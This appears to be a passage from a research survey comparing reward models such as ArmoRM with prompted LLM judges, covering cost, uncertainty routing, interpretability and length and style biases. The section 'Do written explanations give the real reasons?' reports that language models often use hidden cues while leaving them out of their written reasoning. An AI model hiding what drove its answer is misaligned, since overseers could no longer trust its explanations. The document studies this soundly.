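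*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives run times for a reward model of ArmoRM's size on four A100 GPUs. These work out to 12 to 14 passes per second per GPU. At 12 per second, 300,000 passes take just under seven hours on one GPU, which costs about $14 if an A100 rents for $2 an hour. ArmoRM should be somewhat faster, because each pass in the paper's experiment covered two responses instead of one.

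The costs for the prompted judges are based on assumed lengths of 200 tokens for the instructions, 100 for the request and 500 for each response. The examples in RewardBench 2 average about 576 tokens, according to Lail and Markham. A pointwise call has 800 input tokens and a pairwise call 1,300. The table uses the half-price batch rates that both companies offer for work that can wait.

| Judge | Pointwise, 100 tokens written | Pointwise, 1,000 written | Pairwise, 100 written | Pairwise, 1,000 written |
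|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $20 | $87 | $108 | $378 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $42 | $204 | $228 | $876 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $780 | $3,480 | $4,320 | $15,120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,950 | $8,700 | $10,800 | $37,800 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $1,650 | – | $9,600 | – |

The judging protocol can change the cost of running the same model by a factor of almost 20. For Opus 5.5, for example, the cost in the first column covers 240 million input tokens at $2 per million and 30 million output tokens at $10 per million. Pairwise judging with reasoning uses 6.5 times as many input tokens and 40 times as many output tokens.

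When ArmoRM came out, cost was a strong argument for using a reward model. Even at today's list prices, GPT-4 Turbo, one of the judges ArmoRM was first compared with, costs more than 80 times as much as Haiku 5.5 for the pointwise job. Averaging eight ratings made Lail and Markham's GPT-5.4 judge about five times as expensive, but doing the same with Haiku 5.5 would still cost less than $100.

A developer who needs only the best of five responses can spend less on pairwise judging by running a knockout tournament. Judging each pair in both orders then takes 480,000 calls instead of 1.2 million. Repeating the same long instructions also costs little, because Anthropic charges 2.5% to 10% of the normal input price for text it has recently processed and stored.

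The reward model's cost depends on the set-up too. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) timed a much smaller reward model, based on DeBERTa, on a laptop GPU. Responses processed together must have the same length, so the software pads the shorter ones with filler. With every response padded to a fixed length, the GPU scored 10 responses per second in batches of eight. Grouping responses of similar length first raised this to 54 per second. At those speeds, 300,000 responses would take over eight hours with fixed-length padding and about an hour and a half with grouping.

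### Measured hours for checklist grading

The checklist judge produced better-labelled training data than ArmoRM but was much more expensive to run. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B on a machine with eight H100 GPUs to grade two responses to each of about 130,000 prompts.

| Ratings averaged per checklist item | Hours on eight H100s | GPU-hours |
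|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 256 |
| 5 | 40 | 320 |
| 10 | 72 | 576 |
| 25 | 92 | 736 |

Labelling with 25 ratings took 30 times as long as training a policy on the labels, which took about three hours on the same kind of machine. An 8-billion-parameter reward model running at 12 passes per second would need about six GPU-hours on the older A100 to score the 260,000 responses. The judge is nine times larger, and it rates each checklist item separately and repeatedly.

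Using five ratings instead of 25 cut the time by more than half. Policies trained with five ratings did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but their gains on FollowBench were less consistent, especially for constraints on a response's content or situation. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the full method is too expensive for many developers.

### Scoring during reinforcement learning

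Reinforcement learning needs many more scores than labelling a fixed dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a run with 100,000 batches of 512 prompts and eight responses per prompt, which needs about 400 million scores. That run is exceptionally long, and the same set-up with 1,000 batches, more like the experiments in the previous section, needs 4.1 million.

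At 12 passes per second, a reward model needs about 95 GPU-hours to produce 4.1 million scores, which costs $190 at the rental price assumed above. Batch discounts don't suit this work, because the policy cannot update until the scores arrive. At standard prices, pointwise ratings in which the judge writes 100 tokens each would cost about $530 with Haiku 5.5 and $21,000 with Opus 5.5. At 1,000 tokens per rating, Opus 5.5 would cost about $95,000.

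Waiting time can be a bigger problem than price. The hosted DeepSeek-R1 that Xu and colleagues used could process 200 requests per minute. At that rate, judging each batch of 4,096 responses would take 20 minutes, and 1,000 batches would take two weeks. A faster service avoids this limit. So does running the judge on the developer's own GPUs, but that takes hardware away from training. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, each run uses three GPUs, one of which only runs the judge.

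Scoring responses with a reward model usually takes up a small part of each training step. Pulipaka and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which generating the responses took more than 85% of the time and updating the policy took about 10%. Doubling the reward model's speed therefore shortens training only slightly.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to the expensive judge

Xu and colleagues used a reward model for most comparisons and routed the ones it was unsure about to DeepSeek-R1, a prompted reasoning model. Their reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, takes in both responses at once and outputs the difference in their quality. They avoided the usual single-response scores because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed level, so two equally good reward models can give the same response different scores even when both are sure which response is better.

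Xu and colleagues wanted to route comparisons to a stronger judge when they were unlike the training data, but not when the responses were about equally good, since a stronger judge cannot settle a matter of taste. They used SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which estimates unfamiliarity in the same forward pass as the score.

The method turns the model's final internal state into a list of features, φ. After training, one more run through the training data produces a table, Σ, whose values are small for combinations of features that the data covered well. The uncertainty of a new comparison is

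u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where λ is a fixed scaling factor. In a simplified case with a single feature equal to 1, and with λ and the method's other constant set to 1, u is 1.41 before the model has any training data. After 100 evenly matched training pairs with that feature, it is 1.02.

The model divides its raw score difference by u, which is larger for unfamiliar pairs, so its predictions for those pairs are closer to 50%. A raw difference of 2 would give an 88% chance that the first response is better when u is 1.02, but 80% when u is 1.41. If u is above a threshold, the program discards the model's answer and has DeepSeek-R1 judge the pair instead, either picking a winner or declaring a tie. Lowering the threshold sends more pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

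For comparison, Xu and colleagues sent the same number of pairs chosen at random. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Threshold | RewardBench pairs sent | Accuracy, doubtful pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | RM-Bench pairs sent | Accuracy, doubtful pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No routing | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
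| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All pairs sent | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 86% of the possible gain, compared with 36% when the pairs were chosen at random. The gain came mostly from maths and code. On RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 96% of the maths pairs and the reward model on 60%, but on safety their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

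Comparing methods at an equal number of calls makes uncertainty routing look somewhat better than it is, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge the doubtful pairs. In 540 seconds, uncertainty routing scored 90.6% on RewardBench. Random routing made more calls in almost the same time and scored 89.1%. Uncertainty routing therefore led by 1.5 points at nearly equal time, compared with 2.4 or 2.5 points at an equal number of calls.

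The reward model in this experiment was also weak, trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs. Skywork-V2 alone scores higher on both benchmarks than DeepSeek-R1 did when it judged every pair, so sending Skywork-V2's uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 might make the results worse. Routing helps only if the expensive judge does better than the reward model on the pairs it receives, as GPT-5.6 with reasoning does on hard exam questions.

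Routing between judges also needs a good measure of uncertainty. Lail and Markham tried using the spread of a small prompted judge's ratings to decide when to use a large one, but the spread predicted the small judge's mistakes only weakly (0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Uncertainty estimates from reward models may work better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. When the 30% of comparisons it was least certain about were left out, its accuracy was 2.8 points higher on PPE Correctness and 4.6 to 7.3 points higher on RMB.

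Xu and colleagues then used their router to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 20,000 prompts. The model generated four responses to each prompt, and the reward for a response was its average difference in quality from the other three.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| None | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| 6.6%, doubtful | 28.9 | 26.3 |
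| 9.0%, doubtful | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| 18.3%, doubtful | 29.8 | 26.5 |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| 9.3%, random | 27.7 | 25.1 |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5 | 26.0 |

Routing added at most 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and 1.1 on AlpacaEval. These gains could be partly noise. A policy trained with 6.4% of pairs sent at random to a better judge scored 1.6 points lower on Arena-Hard than the policy trained without routing, even though using a better judge should not hurt. The experiment doesn't include a policy trained with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it cannot show how much of the possible improvement routing achieved.

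### Letting one judge decide when to think

CAMEL applies a similar idea within a single model. Zhu and colleagues built this trained generative judge from Qwen3-14B. It first outputs one token, A or B, and a program calculates its confidence from the probabilities of the two options:

confidence = | log P(A) − log P(B) |

If the confidence is at least 5, the first verdict is final. A confidence of 5 means that one option is about 148 times as probable as the other, or 99.3% against 0.7%. If the confidence is lower, the model writes a short reflection and gives a final verdict, which can differ from the first.

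Zhu and colleagues included every preference pair twice in the training data, once with A as the forced first verdict and once with B. The reward depended only on the final verdict, so the model could not do well by always repeating the first one.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token only | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Reflection when confidence is below 5 | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
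| Reflection every time | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

Reflecting only when unsure gave 70% of the benefit of reflecting every time. The forced first verdicts used in training seem less crucial than Zhu and colleagues claim. A version trained without them averaged 82.7 when it reflected every time, 0.2 points lower than the version trained with them.

Developers can use the same confidence measure with an untrained prompted judge if they can see its token probabilities. Zhu and colleagues first found the link between confidence and accuracy in the original Qwen3-14B. But reflection raised that model's average by only 1.9 points, so there was less to gain from deciding when to use reflection.

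CAMEL's accuracy is also well below that of the best reward model, Skywork-V2, which averages 89.7 on the same three benchmarks without generating any text. Zhu and colleagues did not include Skywork-V2 in their comparison.

### Costs other than running the judge

Training a reward model can cost little if the data already exist. ArmoRM's gate, for example, took only a few minutes to train. Collecting good data costs more. *Diffusion Reward Models* puts the training sets of industrial reward models at tens of millions of curated preferences, and Skywork-V2 also needed a team of annotators.

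A developer who downloads a finished reward model avoids these costs, but the reward model may work poorly with the policy if the two were built from different base models. A developer who trains a reward model may have to retrain it when the policy moves to a new base model or when the standards for a good response change.

A prompted judge needs no training data, but someone has to write the prompt and test it against labelled examples. With a hosted model, the developer also has to repeat the tests when the provider retires a version, and cannot assume that old and new scores are comparable.

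Prices can also change. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the GPT-5.6 Sol price is a promotion guaranteed only until November 21, 2026. Anthropic introduced one model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and those prices are due to rise to $3 and $15 after August 2026. Its newer models also split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so a judge can cost more to run even at the same price per token.

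Running an open model on one's own hardware avoids these changes. It is also becoming the main option for fine-tuning a judge, since OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and is winding it down.

### At what volume is each kind cheaper?

A reward model usually has a higher fixed cost and a lower cost per response. The volume at which it becomes cheaper is

break-even volume = extra fixed cost / (prompted judge's cost per response − reward model's cost per response)

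At the speed and rental price used above, an 8-billion-parameter reward model costs about $46 to score a million responses. The table compares this cost with that of pointwise prompted judges at batch prices. We assume that setting up a downloaded reward model costs $1,000 more in staff time than writing a prompt, and that training a new one costs $50,000 more.

| Prompted judge | Cost per million responses | Break-even with a downloaded reward model | Break-even with one's own reward model |
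|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, 100 tokens written | $65 | 53 million responses | 2.7 billion |
| Opus 5.5, 100 tokens written | $2,600 | 390,000 | 20 million |
| Opus 5.5, 1,000 tokens written | $11,600 | 87,000 | 4.3 million |

If the alternative is a frontier model, a downloaded reward model starts to save money at around 100,000 to 400,000 responses, about the size of the labelling example. Training a reward model to save money makes sense only for several long reinforcement learning runs or similar volumes. Compared with Haiku 5.5, the saving is too small to matter at almost any volume, and a modest change in GPU rental prices could reverse it, so accuracy is a better basis for choosing between the two.

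A prompted judge is cheaper than a reward model for small jobs. Comparing two models' responses to 500 prompts, showing each pair in both orders, takes 1,000 calls. That would cost about $13 if Opus 5.5 writes 1,000 tokens per call.

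## Can people see and change what a judge values?

Users can see ArmoRM's 19 ratings and their weights, but not what in the response led to each rating. A prompted judge can explain its verdict in ordinary language, but the explanation may leave out what produced the verdict. Prompted judges are easier to change, because a developer can write a new criterion instead of collecting new ratings. However, they follow criteria less reliably when the criteria go against what people usually prefer.

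### Three meanings of transparency

"Transparency" can mean access to a model's weights. Anyone can download ArmoRM and examine its internal states, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this with GPT-6 or Claude. This access depends on whether the developer releases the weights, not on whether the model is a reward model or a prompted judge. Open models such as Qwen3 can serve as prompted judges, and Nadaf points out that outsiders cannot inspect the proprietary reward models that leading companies use in training.

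The word can also mean a readable breakdown of the verdict, such as ArmoRM's ratings, a completed checklist or a written explanation.

In the most demanding sense, seeing what a judge values means having a true account of what caused its verdict. People can test such an account. If a response scored badly because it was dishonest, making it honest and changing nothing else should raise its score. An easy-to-read breakdown of the score may fail this test.

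### What ArmoRM's ratings tell a user

For any response, a user can get ArmoRM's 19 ratings and the gate's weights, and work out how much each rating contributed to the final score. This breakdown is exact because ArmoRM calculates the score as a weighted sum.

ArmoRM shows its rating for each quality, such as honesty, but not what in the response led to that rating. Each rating is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers, which come from a backbone already trained to predict overall preference. The weights for "honesty" are the ones that best predicted GPT-4's honesty ratings in UltraFeedback. If GPT-4 tended to give higher honesty ratings to long or confident responses, ArmoRM probably will too. The name "honesty" therefore doesn't establish that ArmoRM can tell honest responses from dishonest ones, only that it learned to imitate GPT-4's honesty ratings.

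*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) criticises the ArmoRM paper for not evaluating the ratings individually. In the ArmoRM paper, Wang and colleagues report accuracy only for the final score.

The gate's weights are also hard to interpret, because many of the ratings rise and fall together. Suppose response A leads response B by 0.10 on helpfulness and by 0.11 on instruction following. Together, these two ratings give A a lead of 0.061 if their weights are 0.5 and 0.1, and 0.065 if the weights are swapped. The gate's training depends only on the final scores, so it barely favours one set of weights over the other. But a user reading the weights would conclude that helpfulness matters five times as much as instruction following in the first case, and a fifth as much in the second. The overlap between ratings may be why code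 complexity had the largest weight when a user asked for synonyms of "beautiful".

Li and colleagues object that the gate is opaque. A user can read the weights for one prompt, but a neural network produces them, so the only practical way to find out which prompts give safety a low weight is to try many. ENCORE's fixed weights avoid this problem but cannot adapt to the prompt.

### Looking inside with reward-lens

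Nadaf's *reward-lens* library traces the score further back, to parts of the backbone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, each with an attention component and a feed-forward component. The model's final state is the sum of the input embedding and the outputs of these 64 components, so multiplying each term by the reward model's scoring weights gives its share of the score.

Nadaf tested whether the score depended on the components with the largest shares. The test runs the model on the better response of a pair while replacing one component's output with its output for the worse response, then measures how much the score changes. The table shows the correlation between ranking the components by share and ranking them by score change, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

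| Pair tested | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

A component's share was a poor predictor of its causal effect on the score. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward component had the largest share, 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first feed-forward component's output changed the score by 30 points.

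Nadaf's explanation is that other components can make up for the loss of a late one, while everything later depends on the early ones. So the large effect of the first component is weak evidence that it contains anything like a preference, because swapping its output may just garble the text for the rest of the model. Each correlation comes from a single pair, so the exact figures mean little. Testing one pair this way takes about 30 minutes on an A100 GPU, while calculating the shares takes about ten seconds.

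Nadaf also looked for conflicts between qualities. The library represents a quality as a direction in the model's internal state, found by averaging the differences between better and worse responses. It compares directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. It treats two qualities as conflicting if their similarity is below −0.3.

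The comparison covered four qualities: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The similarities between their directions ranged from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM and from 0.534 to 0.917 in the Skywork model, so no two qualities conflicted in either model. A similarity of 0.954 means two of ArmoRM's qualities have almost the same direction.

These four directions differ from ArmoRM's 19 ratings. The library can extract and compare the weights of all 19, but Nadaf reports no results from doing so, and it is not known whether any conflict. The analysis of shares also left out the gate.

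One result suggests that ArmoRM processes different qualities somewhat differently. Nadaf listed the ten components with the largest shares for each quality and compared the lists. The overlap between lists was 82% to 100% for the Skywork model and 43% to 67% for ArmoRM. This is weak evidence, though, because the shares did not predict causal effects.

### Sparse features and concept bottlenecks

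Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that a rating such as helpfulness is too broad to explain a score and too expensive to collect. Their model, SARM, uses thousands of narrower features instead. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal state as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once (at most 192 of 65,536 for Llama-3 8B).

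They attach the autoencoder halfway up the language model, discard the layers above it, and train the result on 80,000 ordinary preference pairs. The score is

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆₅₅₃₆z₆₅₅₃₆

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Inactive features have a strength of zero and add nothing.

The features have no names after training, so GPT-4o describes what the passages that activate each feature have in common. Two features with positive weights were labeled "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations".

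These labels are a language model's guesses and can mislead. The calculations feature is active on technical text, so its positive weight shows that SARM rewards technical text, not that it rewards correct calculations. Checking a single score might also require going through almost 200 features.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues report that SARM outperformed conventional reward models on RewardBench 2, so a reward model can be easier to interpret without being less accurate.

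A concept bottleneck is closer to ArmoRM. It predicts a set of named concepts, then bases the final score only on them. Laguna and colleagues built a reward model that scores ten concepts, including honesty, safety and readability, and weights them according to the prompt. They tried to avoid several of ArmoRM's problems by including each concept only once and using a GPT-4o judge that can label any pair of responses on any concept, whereas ArmoRM's ratings come from different datasets with different raters.

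They also processed the text with the language model Llama-2 7B because it came out before UltraFeedback, the dataset they used. In newer models that had probably been trained on UltraFeedback, the concepts were strongly correlated, and training on concept labels did not improve performance. ArmoRM computes its ratings from a backbone already trained on preference data, so it may have the same problem.

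Labelling every concept for every pair is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues tested ways of choosing which labels to collect. The best method favours labels on which the model's sampled predictions are confident but contradict each other. If half the predictions give response A a 95% chance of being more honest and the other half give it 5%, the label is worth about 0.71 bits of information by this measure, compared with zero if every prediction is 50%.

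This method improved the accuracy of the concepts faster than choosing labels at random, but both approaches gave about the same accuracy on overall preferences. A reward model's score on a preference benchmark is therefore poor evidence that its named concepts are accurate. The experiment compared ways of choosing labels, so it does not show how much the bottleneck itself reduces accuracy.

### Do written explanations give the real reasons?

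*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a way to test judges for invented justifications and reviews earlier evidence about language models in general. Models often used hidden cues in a prompt to reach an answer but left them out of their written reasoning. Newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

A prompted judge's explanation can be incomplete in the same way. Suppose a judge changes its verdict when a developer swaps the order of two responses. Both of its explanations may describe real strengths and weaknesses, but if neither mentions the order, they leave out something that affected the verdict.

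It is easier to test whether an explanation supports its verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b check this for two smaller judges on medical and scientific questions. In seven of eight settings, explanations written after the verdict supported it more often than those written before it. But a later explanation cannot have caused the verdict, so their agreement may only show that the model is good at justifying a decision it has already made.

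Using a language model as the checker creates a further problem. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this on explanations of why a request had been denied. An explanation counted as valid if changing the facts it named, and no others, would get the request approved, which the researchers could check exactly. Three language models rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5. Their ratings barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. A model can therefore be a good checker, depending on the question and the model, but the researchers needed the exact check to find out which models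 were good enough.

Developers can run a similar test on a preference judge without a second model. They can correct the fault named in the judge's explanation, leave the rest of the response unchanged and run the judge again. If they repeat this on many responses and the verdict rarely changes, the named faults were probably not decisive. The same test works for ArmoRM's ratings.

### Can a developer reproduce a verdict?

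ArmoRM's weights are fixed, so it will give the same response the same score years from now, apart from small rounding differences between machines. An open prompted model can be almost as reproducible if the developer keeps the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings.

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how stable prompted judges are by running each judgement five times and comparing all ten pairs of verdicts. If four verdicts are "yes" and one is "no", six of the ten pairs match, which gives 60% agreement. Judges that gave a verdict without an explanation were the most consistent. Putting all the criteria into one call lowered agreement in seven of eight settings. Ratings from 0 to 10 appeared more stable than yes/no verdicts, also in seven of eight settings, but the measure favours ratings because it counts two that differ by one point as 90% agreement.

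These tests kept the model fixed, so they cannot show whether a hosted model's verdicts will stay the same after an update. A developer can measure that by running the old and new versions on the same responses, but only while the provider offers both. After the provider withdraws the old version, the developer can no longer reproduce its verdicts, even if they saved them.

### Changing the weights or changing the words

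A user who disagrees with the weights set by ArmoRM's gate can replace them without any training, for example to base the score entirely on helpfulness. Without the verbosity penalty, though, this score could still be higher for long responses.

Changing the weights on ArmoRM's ratings cannot make it judge a quality that none of them covers. A company that wants responses to match its house style would first have to collect many responses rated for that style, then train a twentieth rating on them.

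SARM allows finer changes, because raising or lowering one feature's weight has no effect on responses where that feature is inactive. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues adjusted a group of safety features, scores changed substantially on the dataset they targeted and very little on their original data. This too works only for features the autoencoder has found.

With a prompted judge, the company could describe its house style in the prompt. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested how well judges follow such instructions, using 10,794 comparisons from Chatbot Arena on creative and everyday requests. Annotators found both responses acceptable in more than 92% of a sample of 50 comparisons, so the choice was often a matter of taste.

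For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria favouring response A and another favouring response B, so one set supported the response the voter had chosen and the other supported the one the voter had rejected. A judge that followed the criteria perfectly would score 100% with both. A standard reward model cannot use criteria, so it picks the same response with either set. Skywork-V2 picked the voter's choice 68% of the time, so it would be right only 32% of the time under the opposite criteria.

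The table shows accuracy on topics that Jia and colleagues kept out of their training data. In the last column, the criteria mostly favour the rejected response, but the researchers replaced some with criteria that favour the voter's choice.

| Judge | Criteria favour the voter's choice | Criteria favour the rejected response | Mixed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 95.7 | 89.3 | 72.1 |
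| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 95.1 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 86.2 | 78.6 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to compare two responses | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to score one response at a time | 78.4 | 76.0 | 65.6 |

The prompted judges usually followed the criteria, but made more mistakes when the criteria contradicted the voter's choice. GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 4.3% to 10.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4.9% to 16.7%. Jia and colleagues conclude that these models have learned the majority's preferences and still partly rely on them. Each label is one person's vote rather than a majority decision, but across many comparisons voters will tend to choose the response that most people would like.

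Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote less convincing criteria for the weaker responses. The trained judge scored 97.5%, so the criteria did contain enough information to identify the right response. But that judge had learned from other criteria written by GPT-4o, so it may have picked up GPT-4o's phrasing. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also no longer current, and newer models may follow unpopular criteria better.

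The trained judge shows that developers can also steer a trained model with words if its training includes written criteria. The judge's two versions used the same base model, but the one that saw both responses together was about 20 points more accurate than the one that scored them separately. Criteria such as "more detailed" are easier to apply in a direct comparison.

Jia and colleagues then used the more accurate version to rank 12 language models. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first for in-depth analysis and last for conciseness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.83, where −1 would be a complete reversal.

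### Using single ratings in place of people

Because ArmoRM outputs its ratings separately, researchers can also use one of them alone. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing benchmarks could be made to rank language models as people would. They had no human ranking of the more than 4,000 models in their data, so they scored each model's responses to IFEval's prompts with ArmoRM's HelpSteer helpfulness rating and, separately, with its UltraFeedback honesty rating. They treated the resulting rankings as correct.

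They then weighted each of about 21,000 questions from five other benchmarks to make the models' total scores reproduce a target ranking. The table shows the results for models with more than 30 billion parameters, which they had left out when choosing the weights. Two other reward models supplied rankings for comparison.

| Source of the target ranking | Correlation, all questions equal | Correlation, questions reweighted |
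|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, helpfulness | 0.331 | 0.710 |
| ArmoRM, honesty | 0.368 | 0.730 |
| GPT-2 reward model, helpfulness | 0.052 | 0.387 |
| DPA reward model, honesty | 0.319 | 0.713 |

Reweighting clearly helped predict what ArmoRM would prefer. Treating this as a prediction of what people would prefer assumes that each rating measures the human judgement it is named after. The honesty rating is only indirectly tied to human judgement, because ArmoRM learned it from GPT-4 rather than from people. Honesty may also rarely matter in responses to IFEval's prompts, which test whether a model obeys checkable constraints. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may not capture the full variety of human preferences.

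The results also raise doubts about whether ArmoRM's helpfulness and honesty ratings measure different things. Its helpfulness results are much closer to its honesty results than to the GPT-2 helpfulness model's results. That could be because the GPT-2 model is small and weak, or because ArmoRM's two ratings rank language models in nearly the same order. ArmoRM's 19 ratings are not all interchangeable, though, since the reweighted correlation for its verbosity rating was only 0.222. People could check this directly by ranking some of the models for helpfulness and, separately, for honesty, then seeing whether each rating agrees best with the human ranking of the same name.

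## Which biases does each kind carry?

Reward models and prompted judges share most of their known biases. The clearest difference is that a prompted judge comparing two responses may favour one because of its position, which cannot happen when a reward model scores each response alone. Current prompted judges rarely show this bias strongly, though. Older judges of both kinds often favoured long responses, but several newer ones penalise padding. ArmoRM favours gender and occupational stereotypes, but there are no equivalent results for prompted judges.

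### Length

Longer responses win more often in preference data, partly because they tend to contain more useful information. A reward model can learn to reward length itself, even when the response is just repetitive. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews evidence of this and notes that prompted judges also favour long responses, though not to the same degree as people do.

ArmoRM's verbosity penalty was tuned to give zero correlation on UltraFeedback, so it may be too weak or too strong on other data, where ratings may rise more or less steeply with verbosity. Even a zero correlation can hide a preference for length within each prompt, as in this invented example:

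| Prompt | Words in response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.7 |

Across all four responses, the correlation between length and score is zero, yet the longer response to each prompt scores higher. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) warn that corrections based on correlations pooled across prompts may fail in best-of-N sampling, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

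In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) measured ArmoRM's remaining length effect on pairs of short descriptions of everyday situations. Each extra token in a description raised the odds of ArmoRM preferring it by about 7%. This was the smallest effect among the five reward models they studied closely, and the largest was about 15%. The descriptions averaged under 15 words, so these figures are weak evidence about full-length responses.

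*PIKA* (2025) used longer texts and had a reward model choose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The model chose the longest response 31% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. The chosen responses were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones on average.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems, pairing a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. An older model based on DeBERTa did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, including Skywork-V2, were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Skywork-V2's scores still correlated positively with length on RewardBench 2 (0.27), so a raw correlation is a poor guide to how a judge responds to padding.

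Prompted judges have changed in a similar way. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted a bias if a change that should not matter reliably altered at least 5 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did. All five judges were biased against the better answer when it contained redundant sentences, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding.

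This is less clearly a mistake than the reward models' penalty. Both answers in these pairs were correct and differed mainly in clarity, so padding could have made the better one worse. In the experiment by Fein and colleagues, the unpadded answer was wrong.

Padding can sway small prompted judges. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse response, Qwen3-4B kept its original verdict on 74% of pairs without reasoning and 83% with it.

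Correcting for length bias can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two corrections weakened the link between length and score, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people wanted the longer response. Checklists don't avoid length bias either. In another experiment the paper cites, criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90% of the total weight, and longer responses satisfied more of them.

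Fein and colleagues tried a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged the reward model's final internal states for verbose and concise correct answers and took the difference as a "length direction", p, scaled to have length 1. They then removed that direction from each new state h before scoring:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

With 64 responses per prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and score within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. This method requires access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used on a hosted GPT or Claude judge.

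### Style against correctness

RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh correctness. The correct response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the wrong response is more elaborate in hard pairs. A judge unaffected by style would score the same on all three. The table uses scores from Liu and colleagues.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Drop from easy to hard |
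|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 24.6 |
| Skywork-27B, version 0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B version | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-V2 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |

ArmoRM and Skywork-27B were equally accurate when the styles matched, but style affected Skywork-27B much more, and it did worse than guessing on hard pairs. Skywork-V2's accuracy dropped less, by about 10 points.

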